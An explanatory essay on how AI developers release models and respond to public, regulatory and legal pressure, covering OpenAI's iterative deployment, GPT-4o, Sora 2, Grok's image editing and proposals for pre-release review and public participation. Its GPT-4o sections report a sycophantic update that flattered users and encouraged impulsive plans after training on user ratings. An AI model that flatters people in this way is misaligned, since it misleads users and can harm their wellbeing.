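Most people can react to an AI product only after its launch, by complaining, cancelling a subscription or using it in unexpected ways. OpenAI treats these reactions as safety information. Under its policy of iterative deployment, it releases a system, watches how people use it, and applies what it learns to that system and the next. Public pressure has changed some products within days, though companies have responded fastest to paying customers and to groups that could sue them.

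### How iterative deployment works

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company once expected AI to change the world in a sudden jump. It therefore treated early systems more cautiously than their abilities seemed to require, for example by withholding GPT-2 in 2019. The company now expects a series of gradually more useful systems. If that is right, developers can learn how to make the next system safe by studying the current one in use, and society has time to adapt.

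When OpenAI published this statement in March 2025, its former head of policy research, Miles Brundage, accused the company of rewriting its history. He also argued that the policy favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). The staged release of GPT-2 partly supports his first complaint, because it was close to what OpenAI now calls iterative deployment. His second complaint is more serious, because a company that relies on evidence from real use must release a model before it can collect that evidence.

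According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first gives a new version of ChatGPT to a small number of users. Staff look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people prefer, and how people use the model. In-house specialists also talk to it at length in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". After launch, staff keep monitoring use and feedback. They can rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives in every conversation) within hours and restore an earlier version in about a day.

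In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, sycophantic. The model flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April and could see the problem by Sunday. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

User feedback helped OpenAI find the fault but had also helped cause it. OpenAI had begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Users who tried the update before launch liked it, while some specialists felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' reactions, which it later called "the wrong call", and promised to block future launches over such behaviour even when the ratings were good. Users rate an answer seconds after reading it, before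 they can tell whether following its advice was good for them, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company had relied too much on short-term feedback.

### The removal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Willison (2025) noted on his blog that each ChatGPT account lost GPT-4o and the other older models as soon as it received GPT-5. Many users found GPT-5 colder. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, some wrote in a Reddit discussion with Sam Altman that the change had disrupted their routines, and others wrote that they had cancelled their subscriptions.

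The day after the launch, Altman told users that GPT-4o would return for ChatGPT Plus subscribers, and that OpenAI would decide how long to keep it based on how much they used it. By 12 August the model was available by default on all paid plans, and he promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. Altman also admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's traits, as TechRadar's *So many ChatGPT users have said they're missing the older GPT-4o model* reported.

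Customers were probably the main reason for this reversal. Altman credited their feedback directly, and he restored GPT-4o only for paying users, although free users had lost it too.

The reversal lasted about six months. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The 15 days' notice was longer than in August, but short for people who had built their work around the model. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but did not specify whether this meant all users or only those on paid plans. If it meant all users, the number could still have been in the hundreds of thousands, since ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users as early as April 2025.

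OpenAI also wrote that the complaints had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had warmer personalities and more settings for tone. It then removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Users' influence on the general style of later models may therefore outlast any particular model they ask for.

By the time OpenAI retired GPT-4o, the company faced eight lawsuits alleging that the model's overly affirming answers had contributed to suicides and mental health crises. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press reports, presents the lawsuits as a reason for the retirement, but OpenAI's announcement does not mention them. The subscribers who asked for GPT-4o's warmth in August probably did not include the people it had harmed most.

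### Sora 2 and copyrighted characters

OpenAI launched Sora 2, a video generator with its own app, on 30 September 2025. The app would not show recognisable public figures without their consent, but users could generate copyrighted characters unless the owner opted out. Within days people had made videos of Pikachu, Mario and SpongeBob, including one of SpongeBob as a dictator, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2*.

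Cartoon Brew reported that talent agencies and studios warned their clients to opt out, and that legal experts predicted lawsuits. On 3 October, three days after the launch, Altman promised character owners control "similar to the opt-in model" used for people's likenesses, including the power to block a character completely. He also planned to share revenue with owners who allowed their characters to appear.

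In *Sora update #1*, Altman wrote that OpenAI had discussed the issue at length before launch, but that with a product out it could "do more than just theorize". ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a blog that had criticised the launch the day before, called the change predictable and accused OpenAI of stirring up controversy for publicity. There is no public proof of that motive. But OpenAI could have known without a launch that studios object to unauthorised use of their characters, and it had already decided to ask real people for permission.

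Rights holders had more effect on Sora 2 than ordinary users, many of whom were happily making the videos that the new rule would restrict. The press spread examples of these videos, but the rights holders had the legal claim. Scientific American's *Marilyn Monroe in Game of Thrones?* compares the case to that of YouTube, which began checking every upload for copyrighted material only after a lawsuit. With Sora 2, the prospect of lawsuits seems to have been enough to prompt the change.

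There was little time to see whether the new rule worked, because OpenAI shut down the Sora app in March 2026, less than six months after launch. A planned $1 billion investment from Disney then collapsed.

### OpenAI's plans for adult content

In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults who had verified their age. OpenAI twice delayed this "adult mode", and on 25 March 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely. Unlike in the other cases, the pressure worked before release.

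Most of that pressure came from OpenAI's own staff, investors and advisers (The Next Web, *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt*, 2026). The OECD's *OpenAI Faces Backlash Over ChatGPT 'Adult Mode'* (2026) reports that advisers had warned that users could form unhealthy emotional attachments, and that failures in the age checks could have let millions of minors see explicit material.

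Accounts differ on why OpenAI shelved the adult mode. The Financial Times' anonymous sources pointed to investors' criticism and internal resistance, according to heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode*. TechSpot reported that OpenAI told reporters it was concentrating on other products and wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats before making a decision. Both explanations could be true, since a company that has to choose between products can easily drop a risky feature.

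Shelving the feature went against the wishes of many participants in OpenAI's 2025 survey on the Model Spec. But the advisers' warnings suggest that a survey of adults was not enough, because it could not show whether OpenAI could keep children out.

### Grok's image editing

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI. People can use it through an account on X, Musk's social network, or as a separate service. In late 2025 and early January 2026, users had it edit photos of real people to undress them or put them in bikinis, and shared the results on X.

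The research group AI Forensics studied images from posts mentioning Grok between 25 December and 1 January. It found that 53% contained people in "minimal attire", according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. Of these, 81% showed people who appeared to be women and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, but an AI model estimated the ages. The figures do not measure how many images showed real people who had not consented.

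Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting users (Ofcom, 2026). X limited image generation to paying subscribers, which critics called "monetizing abuse", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. Musk accused Britain of looking for an excuse for censorship. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. California disclosed its own investigation on 14 January, and hours later X announced much broader limits.

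X said in a statement quoted by DW that Grok's account on X would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for any user. It said Grok would also refuse to generate new images of real people in such clothing, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal".

Researchers and journalists drew attention to the problem, and their work probably led regulators to investigate. But after the early outcry X kept the feature for paying customers, and it announced the broader limits only when two authorities were investigating. X also referred to places where the images are illegal, which suggests that it was responding to the law rather than to public objections, which came from many countries. Ofcom's effect is harder to separate from California's, or from that of the British government, which was threatening action at the same time.

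The first restrictions were incomplete. Matthews (2026) reports that reporters at The Verge could still use Grok to undress people in photographs the next day, and that Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics could do so on Grok's separate website, which X had not mentioned. Reuters also found that Grok produced sexualised images of people even when it was told they had not consented, according to CNA's October article *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*.

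Ofcom could not investigate the creation of images on the separate service because of gaps in Britain's Online Safety Act, but after talks with the regulator, xAI restricted images of real people in revealing clothing there too. By October it had also blocked people in Britain from making or viewing pornography with the separate service's image generator, and stopped its companion chatbots from having sexually explicit conversations with them (Ofcom, 2026). SpaceXAI may have cooperated partly because X was still under investigation and faced a possible fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue.

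Nine months after opening an investigation into X, Ofcom had not decided whether the company broke the law. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that it had narrowed the case to illegal content after X fixed a fault in its age checks for pornography. The regulator brought about a change in the product well before it could complete its investigation.

### Who was heard

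OpenAI restored GPT-4o for subscribers after one day and promised studios control over their characters after three days. Both groups could cost OpenAI money, subscribers by leaving and studios by suing or refusing to license their work. The studios also had agents and lawyers to speak for them, which an independent illustrator might not have.

The women in the Grok images had much less power over xAI. Many had probably never used Grok, so they had no subscription to cancel or rating to give. X's first response kept the tool available to paying users. The women relied on researchers, reporters and regulators to act for them, and how well this worked depended on each country's laws. Children were in a similar position with OpenAI's adult mode, and the company's advisers warned about the danger to them.

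Ratings and usage figures make this imbalance worse because they record what customers like and leave out anyone a customer harms with the product. To hear from those people, a company would need another channel, such as a public way to report harm without an account.

These cases cannot show how often complaints succeed, because all of them received wide press coverage. Many complaints that changed nothing never became news.

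### When correction comes too late

Iterative deployment works best when a fault causes many small harms that people notice quickly, and the company controls the only copy of the model. The sycophantic update met these conditions fairly well. Every ChatGPT user reached the model through OpenAI's servers, so the company could replace it for all of them within days. But it could not undo impulsive decisions people had already made on the model's advice. Similarly, X could stop Grok from making new images, but it could not retrieve the ones people had saved and shared.

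A developer cannot make this kind of correction after releasing a model's weights, because it cannot recall the copies. In its statement on safety, OpenAI accepts that before sharing a model's weights, a company should consider how a malicious user could modify the model.

Public reaction may come too late to prevent a single severe misuse, because there may be no earlier harm to learn from. If a model has 10 million conversations a day and gives harmful advice in one of every 10,000, about 1,000 people receive such advice on the first day, and the company has a good chance of noticing a pattern. But a user who gets the model to help shut down a power grid has no reason to click thumbs-down, and the company may have no clear signal of the misuse until the blackout.

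OpenAI makes a similar distinction. It relies on extensive testing before launch for known severe dangers, and on real use to reveal subtler problems such as a change in tone. It also writes in its safety statement that it might give a model only to trusted users if the model is too dangerous for general release. The limited previews of 2026 followed this approach. Such previews let a company learn from real use while giving fewer potential attackers access, but only the organisations it admits can give feedback.

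## Should governments have a say before release?

The main reason to involve a government before release is that some harms, such as those from a large cyberattack, are irreversible. How much power the government should have is a separate question. The leading developers now accept some form of outside testing, but they disagree about whether anyone outside the company should be able to stop a launch.

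### Who pays when a model causes harm

If a criminal uses an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the harm. Economists call this an externality, a harm that falls on people outside the transaction. A developer that counts only its own losses will accept more risk than is good for society.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) added three reasons why frontier models need special attention. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model once many people have it, and the same abilities soon spread to other models. The paper proposed safety standards, reports to regulators and enforcement of the standards, which could mean penalties or requiring a licence to deploy a model and perhaps even to develop one.

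Several contributors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so this argument came partly from within the industry. They accepted that the models of 2023 did not yet appear to have such dangerous abilities, and warned that badly designed rules could hold back innovation. The first point is now dated, because UK AISI has since watched models carry out complete attacks on simulated company networks.

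One alternative is to make developers pay for harm afterwards, which would give them a reason to test carefully. This could work for moderate harms, but shareholders can lose only what they invested, and a catastrophe could cost more than the whole company is worth. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams, therefore argues for licensing and testing before deployment.

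Dean Ball opposes a central AI regulator but also thinks punishment after the fact is not enough. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) imagines AI agents committing 10,000 frauds in a day. The police would have to pursue each case, while the developer would have little duty to prevent the next one.

### When a review is worth the delay

A simple calculation shows why a company might refuse a review that would benefit society. All the numbers are invented. Suppose a new model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, and a four-week review would prevent 40% of the expected harm. The review's expected benefit is:

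0.01 × $10 billion × 0.40 = $40 million

Each week of delay costs society $5 million, including $2 million that the company loses. If the model causes harm, the company bears only a tenth of it.

| | Society | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit of the review | $40 million | $4 million |
| Cost of four weeks' delay | $20 million | $8 million |
| Result | $20 million gain | $4 million loss |

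The review is worth having, but the company would decline it. If the company had to pay for a fifth of the harm, it would break even on the review, so liability can partly replace regulation.

The result also depends on the cost of delay and on competition. At $15 million a week, a four-week delay costs society $60 million, which exceeds the review's $40 million benefit. The review breaks even at $10 million a week. If another company's model would cause half of the prevented harm anyway, the benefit falls to $20 million, and the review only breaks even at the original $5 million a week.

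The most important of these numbers is the probability that someone will use the model to cause billions of dollars of damage, and nobody knows it for a real model. A laboratory can report that a model completed a simulated attack in three of ten attempts, but that result doesn't measure this probability. The review would be worth $4 million to society if the probability were 0.1% and $400 million if it were 10%. People who disagree about the probability can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the review even if their arithmetic is correct.

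The share of harm that a review prevents is equally uncertain. CAISI and UK AISI have found flaws that developers then fixed, but no one knows how many attacks those fixes stopped. Delay also harms society, partly because users miss benefits without noticing, and partly because some attacks succeed that defenders could have prevented with the new model.

The length of a review is easier to estimate. The US executive order allows up to 30 days, and the government's request delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 by about two weeks. A company can also estimate its own weekly loss, though it has a reason to exaggerate the figure to officials. For a leading developer, $2 million is probably far too low. Even a company at California's $500 million revenue threshold takes in almost $10 million a week from all its products.

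### Can developers judge their own models?

The staff who decide whether a model is safe work for a company that needs to sell it. Common Dreams, citing press reports, says Anthropic has committed to spend at least $518 billion on computing infrastructure over ten years and cannot cancel about 80% of that. A long pause would be very expensive for a developer with such commitments, whatever its safety staff recommended. OpenAI expects competition to intensify as AI speeds up AI development.

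Developers sometimes restrain themselves despite commercial pressure. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview, and OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests. But it is harder for outsiders to identify launches that a company should have cancelled than those it did, because the company holds most of the evidence.

In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) itself considers self-assessment insufficient. It also warns of "evaluator shopping", in which a company hires whichever tester asks the fewest questions. A government could prevent this by assigning testers at random or doing the tests itself. An independent tester has some value even without a veto, because its report makes a bad result harder for the company to overlook.

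### What governments know and what they lack

Governments can test for some dangers better than companies can. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) mentions governments' classified intelligence, secure computers and expertise in defending against cyberattacks and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. A company may be able to tell that its model gives good advice on a difficult step in making a weapon. Intelligence officers may also know that a particular group has been stuck on that step.

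Early access also gives governments time to prepare. They can warn power companies, get flaws in important software fixed and tell other agencies what to watch for. This argument supports notice and testing more than a veto, because officials who receive a model a month early can warn hospitals even if the company makes the final decision.

The government also needs people who can use the access well. In *What Should Be Done*, published in June 2026, Ball wrote that nobody he knew in the Trump administration had experience of frontier AI work. He thought a safety standard written then could be irrelevant by September. In his 2025 paper, he had also pointed out that government agencies tend to adopt new technology slowly, and that Congress can underfund an agency even when both parties support its work. His example was the Bureau of Industry and Security, which had outdated computer systems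 and too little funding to enforce controls on AI chips. The bureau oversees the kind of export controls that the government used against Anthropic a year later.

Ball has experience inside the government, where he helped draft the administration's AI Action Plan. He may also have a conflict of interest, because he joined OpenAI in June 2026, according to The Free Press. He says his essay does not represent the company's views.

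His own paper acknowledges that the American and British testing institutes had, by most accounts, hired capable people. Both have since found flaws that the developers missed. Their record suggests that governments can do this work if they pay for it. OpenAI recommends faster hiring, competitive salaries and access to classified computers for CAISI.

But most of the standards, danger thresholds and qualified testers that such a system needs do not yet exist, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). If Congress made reviews compulsory before CAISI was ready, models could be delayed for reasons unrelated to their safety. OpenAI would avoid this by letting developers release their models if CAISI missed a deadline. That protects developers from a slow agency, but if the government underfunded its testers, compulsory reviews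 would often end without a result.

### The cost of waiting

Ball argues that a developer earns back much of a model's cost during its first few months on sale, before competitors catch up. Each week of review shortens that period. Investors in data centres also expect customers around the world, so limiting new models to about 100 approved companies could undermine their plans.

Some of this loss falls on the company but not on society. A customer who cannot buy the new model may use an older one or a competitor's and still get most of the benefit. Ball also argues that a delay affects the public, because it postpones what developers can learn from real use and the unplanned uses that new businesses would discover. He worries that if only governments and large companies have the best models, they will become even more powerful.

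A limited preview reduces the drawbacks of delay but does not remove them. A bank in the preview can use the model to look for flaws in its software during the review, while a small hospital outside the preview has to wait. Delay is easier to justify for a model that might enable a single catastrophic attack than for a modest update.

Rivals may also release similar models while one developer waits. In *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI*, Schneier (2026) advised readers to assume that other frontier models were no more than a few months behind Anthropic's. If he is right, holding back one model only postpones the danger. An American review also can't stop a foreign developer from publishing weights for anyone to download.

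But a delay can help defenders. If a dangerous ability will become widely available in three months, they can use those months to fix the software that attackers would target. A country can hold a 30-day review without losing its technical lead, because the developer can train its next model while officials test the finished one. The argument about rivals is much stronger against reviews that have no deadline or that the government repeats for every small change.

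### How useful is the comparison with drug approval?

In the United States, a company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. In *Leviathan Waking*, Ball (2026) imagines a country with a large drug industry and no FDA. A company releases a useful drug without going through a voluntary safety programme. A few patients have severe side effects, and the government, which has no experience of regulating drugs, bans it indefinitely.

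Ball wrote this as a parable about Anthropic's Fable 5. It shows how a government without a regular procedure can swing from doing very little to doing far too much. Similarly, Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that officials used emergency export controls and private pressure because they had no standard way to evaluate a model and no milder remedies.

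Drug regulators can injure patients by approving a harmful drug, or leave patients without treatment by approving a good drug too late. The first mistake is more visible. Reporters can interview someone injured by an approved drug, but people rarely know that an unapproved one would have saved them. Officials who expect more blame for the first mistake have a reason to be too cautious, and officials reviewing AI models would have the same reason.

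In June, Ball predicted that officials would show this kind of caution and refuse every request for a general release until they had a safety standard. But about two weeks later they let OpenAI release GPT-5.6 widely, before they had finished their review framework. They were less rigid than he had feared, though one approval does not show that they struck the right balance.

The comparison with drug approval fails because a reviewer of AI would have much weaker evidence. Drug companies can give a drug to volunteers and count how many have side effects. No comparable trial can measure the chance that a determined attacker will misuse a model, because attackers change their methods and the worst outcomes are rare.

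Developers also update their models often, sometimes almost every week, whereas a drug stays the same after approval, so a regulator would have to decide which changes need a new review. Since a model can become outdated within months, a four-week delay takes up a larger part of its useful life than that of a drug doctors prescribe for decades.

Another difference from drugs strengthens the case for reviewing models. A drug's side effects mostly harm the person who chose to take it, who can weigh the risk with a doctor first, while a cyberattack carried out with a model harms people who may never have used it.

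In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* (April 2026), Ball objected to an FDA for AI mainly because of its scope, doubting that one licensing body could deal with every risk of a general-purpose technology. Ball also thought that licensing would concentrate too much power. The scope objection is a good argument against asking a regulator whether a model is safe in general, but it has less force against a review of a few severe dangers. Anthropic's proposal covers four: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

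### Political pressure and regulatory capture

A government that can stop a release can use that power for reasons unrelated to safety, as some observers suspected with Fable 5. The White House had already refused to let Anthropic give Mythos Preview to more companies in the spring of 2026. Officials had no specific legal authority to block the expansion and no set threshold for doing so, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Anthropic complied anyway, probably to avoid making a bad relationship worse.

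Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate", according to the Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*. The think tank fears that a future administration could use the same powers against a company whose models it considers "too woke" or biased.

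These events are strong evidence against leaving the power informal, but weaker evidence against a law that limits it. In a May 2026 blog post, *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, Zvi reports the policy analyst Neil Chilson's argument that informal decisions can be worse than formal regulation because they favour people with connections. Zvi agrees, and adds that companies can't plan around informal decisions. He still thinks a formal review could be right if it covered only the largest models and had procedures that were hard to abuse.

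Anthropic suggests several such limits. The agency could act only on listed violations, such as an inadequate evaluation or an independent finding of significant catastrophic risk, not on its own opinion of a model. It would have to treat equally capable models alike, and might have to ask a court to impose any remedy. In an emergency, it could restrict a model before going to court, but the restriction would expire after a set time unless a court upheld it. Under rules like these, the Commerce Department would have had to give reasons for suspending Fable 5.

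Only Congress can create a formal review system, and President Trump opposes binding regulation. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats in the next Congress, according to 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. For now, the likely alternative to a formal review is the current informal pressure, so it should be compared with that pressure as well as with leaving companies alone.

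Large companies can also influence a regulator until it serves their interests, which economists call regulatory capture. Ball explains in his 2025 paper that this can happen without corruption. In a technical field, companies know more than the officials who supervise them, and the officials gradually come to rely on the companies' judgement. The US review framework carries this risk, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic saw a draft while most smaller developers were left out.

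Other groups could try to capture a regulator too. Lawyers and doctors, for example, could ask it to require a licensed professional to check any AI answer in their field. Ball thinks elected legislators should settle these conflicts openly. A regulator limited to catastrophic risks would be less useful to such groups because it would have no power over ordinary legal or medical advice.

Ball also observed that technology companies had rarely lobbied for rules that would keep out competitors. The leading developers' current proposals partly fit that observation, because they would place most of the burden on those developers. OpenAI would exempt start-ups, as would Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. Anthropic's proposal would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion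 a year on AI research and development.

A company that helped write a weak federal law could also benefit if that law overrode stronger state laws, even without gaining an advantage over smaller competitors. OpenAI wants a federal law that overrides state laws on the same frontier risks. Anthropic would accept this only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest measures in its own proposal.

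### What the developers want

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all wanted independent testing before release. Their proposals differ on what should happen if a model does badly.

| | Who would test models | Could an outside body stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2026 | CAISI, before public release, once it has the capacity | No. It would recommend changes, and the company would decide |
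| Anthropic, June 2026 | Independent evaluators, and eventually perhaps a government agency | Yes, under several of the options it offers |
| Google DeepMind's chief executive, July 2026 | A standards body funded by the developers, with government backing | Not at first. Later, models would have to pass to enter the US market |
| Meta, September 2026 | An outside auditor that the company hires, under the White House accord | No |

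OpenAI has proposed requiring the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation, with developers publishing the findings and explaining how they responded. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, took a stronger tone in September in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He asked Congress for mandatory national rules before it adjourned, and for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. He did not propose that CAISI be able to block a release.

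In an essay in June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared AI models to aircraft, which must pass inspection before they carry passengers. He wanted a government agency to be able to block or withdraw dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Anthropic's detailed framework is more cautious than this comparison suggests. Governments' options include fines and a ban on further releases until a developer corrects a violation, and they could start with a lighter approach. None of the options requires every model to wait for approval.

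In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed that developers at first share models voluntarily for testing, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, passing them would become compulsory. This would be licensing by a private body. He based the idea on the organisation that supervises American stockbrokers, which the industry funds and the government oversees. Most of the new body's board would be independent, but developers would still fund the body that judged their models.

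The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Altman's support is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's proposal, published six weeks earlier, which gives the tester no power to block a model. He may have changed his mind, or he may support only the voluntary first stage.

Meta's signature on the White House accord does not show whether the company would support or oppose a compulsory government review.

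A badly designed rule would hurt developers of open-weight models the most, and they are also the least able to correct a mistake after release. Hassabis would apply the same tests to open and closed models, whatever their country of origin, but he does not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers take part. Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, argues that broad access makes the world safer than technical barriers do. Lehane also defends open models, saying most of them compete on cost and control rather than at the frontier, and he does not want safety rules to be used to restrict them.

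Any of these rules would need a way to identify the models it covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the amount of training computation is becoming a poor guide. OpenAI's small o1-mini model outperformed many frontier models at programming, but almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in California's failed bill, SB 1047. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead cover companies that spend heavily on AI research and examine everything those companies do, including their use of internal models that a review before public release could miss.

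The proposals differ on what would happen if a tester found a serious danger and the developer disagreed. Under OpenAI's plan, the developer could release the model and publish its reasons. In the later stage of Hassabis's plan, the developer could not sell the model in the United States. Under the strictest of Anthropic's options, an agency could order the developer to restrict a model already on sale, or ask a court to issue that order.

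## Should the public have a say before release?

Testing can show what a model can do, but not whether benefits such as better software or faster research justify the risk. That judgment depends on values, and the people an attack would harm may judge differently from the company or the tester. This is the basic case for asking the public before a release, but its supporters often fail to separate three claims that need different evidence.

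One argument for giving the public a say is that people have a right to take part in decisions that could seriously affect them. This is a moral claim that no experiment can prove, but some facts are still relevant, such as who bears the risk and whether those people already have a voice through their government.

Another argument for participation is that it leads to better decisions. One way to support this would be to show that participants contributed something useful that the company lacked, as the Denver residents did when they told planners why they used expensive shops. Comparing many releases with and without public involvement would provide stronger evidence, but none of the known company consultations covered releases.

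Participation might also make people more willing to accept a decision. Evidence for this would have to come from people who did not take part, especially those who disliked the result, because participants' enjoyment of the discussion shows only that the organisers treated them well.

A release process can respect people's right to take part, lead to a good decision, or win public acceptance without doing all three. Suppose a company asks 1,000 randomly chosen people whether to release a model, and they approve. If a criminal then uses it to shut down a hospital, the company has respected people's right to take part, but the decision has turned out badly and the public may not accept it. A committee of experts could also make an excellent decision that the public doesn't trust.

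### What does it mean to "democratise" AI?

AI companies often say they want to democratise AI. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) identifies four meanings of the phrase. Three are mostly about access: letting more people use AI, helping more people build it, and sharing the profits. The fourth, which the paper calls the democratisation of AI governance, is giving more people influence over decisions about AI.

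Researchers also use "democratise" loosely. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) examined papers that described their work as democratising a technology. Of these, 59% did not explain how this would happen and 75% did not state the purpose. When papers did give a purpose, it was mainly to increase access and use.

Wider access can conflict with public control, because the public might prefer to restrict a model. Seger and colleagues use the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs. Few people besides pharmaceutical researchers would benefit from using it directly, but someone could use it to find new toxins for chemical weapons. If only approved researchers had the tool, everyone could still benefit from the medicines. They conclude that governance should come first, since wider access is good only if the people it affects want it.

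By this reasoning, a company that publishes a model's weights gives people access to the model but no say in whether to release it. Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI, defended open release by objecting to "a centralised, unelected entity" controlling such a powerful technology, but his own company made the decision to publish Stable Diffusion.

Seger and colleagues argue for sharing such decisions partly because competition can make companies reckless. They compare AI developers to BP, whose cost-cutting contributed to the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. They also think discussion among people with different values could help settle questions such as how much risk is acceptable.

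They say the aim is legitimacy, "a state of acceptance that the decision-making process was fair and well-considered". This definition combines the claim about rights with the claim about acceptance, but people may accept an unfair process because the organisers presented it well, or reject a fair one because they dislike the result.

### Himmelreich's case against more participation

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, makes five objections:

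1. The call has weak foundations, because it does not answer a real demand for legitimacy.
2. It duplicates existing institutions.
3. Participation takes a lot of resources, and this leads to injustices.
4. It is morally short-sighted, so the public overlooks some problems and creates others.
5. It is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate it.

He would instead make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. For model releases, this could mean better supervision of bodies such as CAISI and the EU's AI Office.

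The second objection is stronger in the European Union than in the United States. The European Commission answers to an elected parliament and can order a company to withdraw a model, so a public panel would repeat some of its work. In the United States, officials review models under an unpublished framework and have no general power to approve releases. Public participation would duplicate much less there, although Himmelreich could reply that Congress should instead give a public agency clear powers.

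Tech Policy Press argues that a tiny fraction of AI development budgets could pay for rapid public input, which weakens the objection that it would cost too much. OpenAI's grants for democratic methods cost $1 million in total, while 0.01% of Anthropic's reported commitments to computing infrastructure would be about $52 million.

People with inflexible jobs or small children find it harder to give up a weekend to take part, so the process can favour those who already have more influence. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* shares the aim of making AI democratically legitimate but proposes indirect oversight because of this civic burden. It also suggests that AI could help large groups deliberate and decide together.

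In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks but warn against dismissing the idea too early. They describe eight "traps", sceptical arguments that seem plausible but rest on misconceptions. Their argument answers people who reject all participation. Himmelreich's position is closer to theirs than his title suggests, since he concludes that the question is more how to democratise AI than whether to do so.

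### When participation is only for show

Other critics support public influence but distrust the exercises that companies run. Sloane and colleagues (2022) criticise "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses people's involvement to make its work look fair while taking their time and knowledge for its own benefit. Birhane and colleagues (2022) warn that participation can make unfair power structures look respectable. They compare this to how colonial rulers turned participation in government into a form of colonial power by taking over local rules and authorities.

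Their criticism is strongest against the claim about acceptance. If a consultation makes people trust a company without giving them any influence, the added trust doesn't show that the consultation succeeded. A useful test is whether any answer from the participants could have changed what the company did. OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec partly passes this test, because the company changed some rules and explained why it declined other proposals.

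In *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2025) reviewed OpenAI's grant programme, interviewed some of the teams and drew on their own participation exercises. They found that the projects shared several assumptions, which the teams mostly left unstated. They encourage other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry. A company that runs its own consultation chooses the question, so it can avoid asking about the release decision.

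Participation can also mean little when participants are poorly prepared. *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes from participants' statements that they did not know the purpose of the task or the basic limitations of language models. It blames the organisers for not making sure that people understood both.

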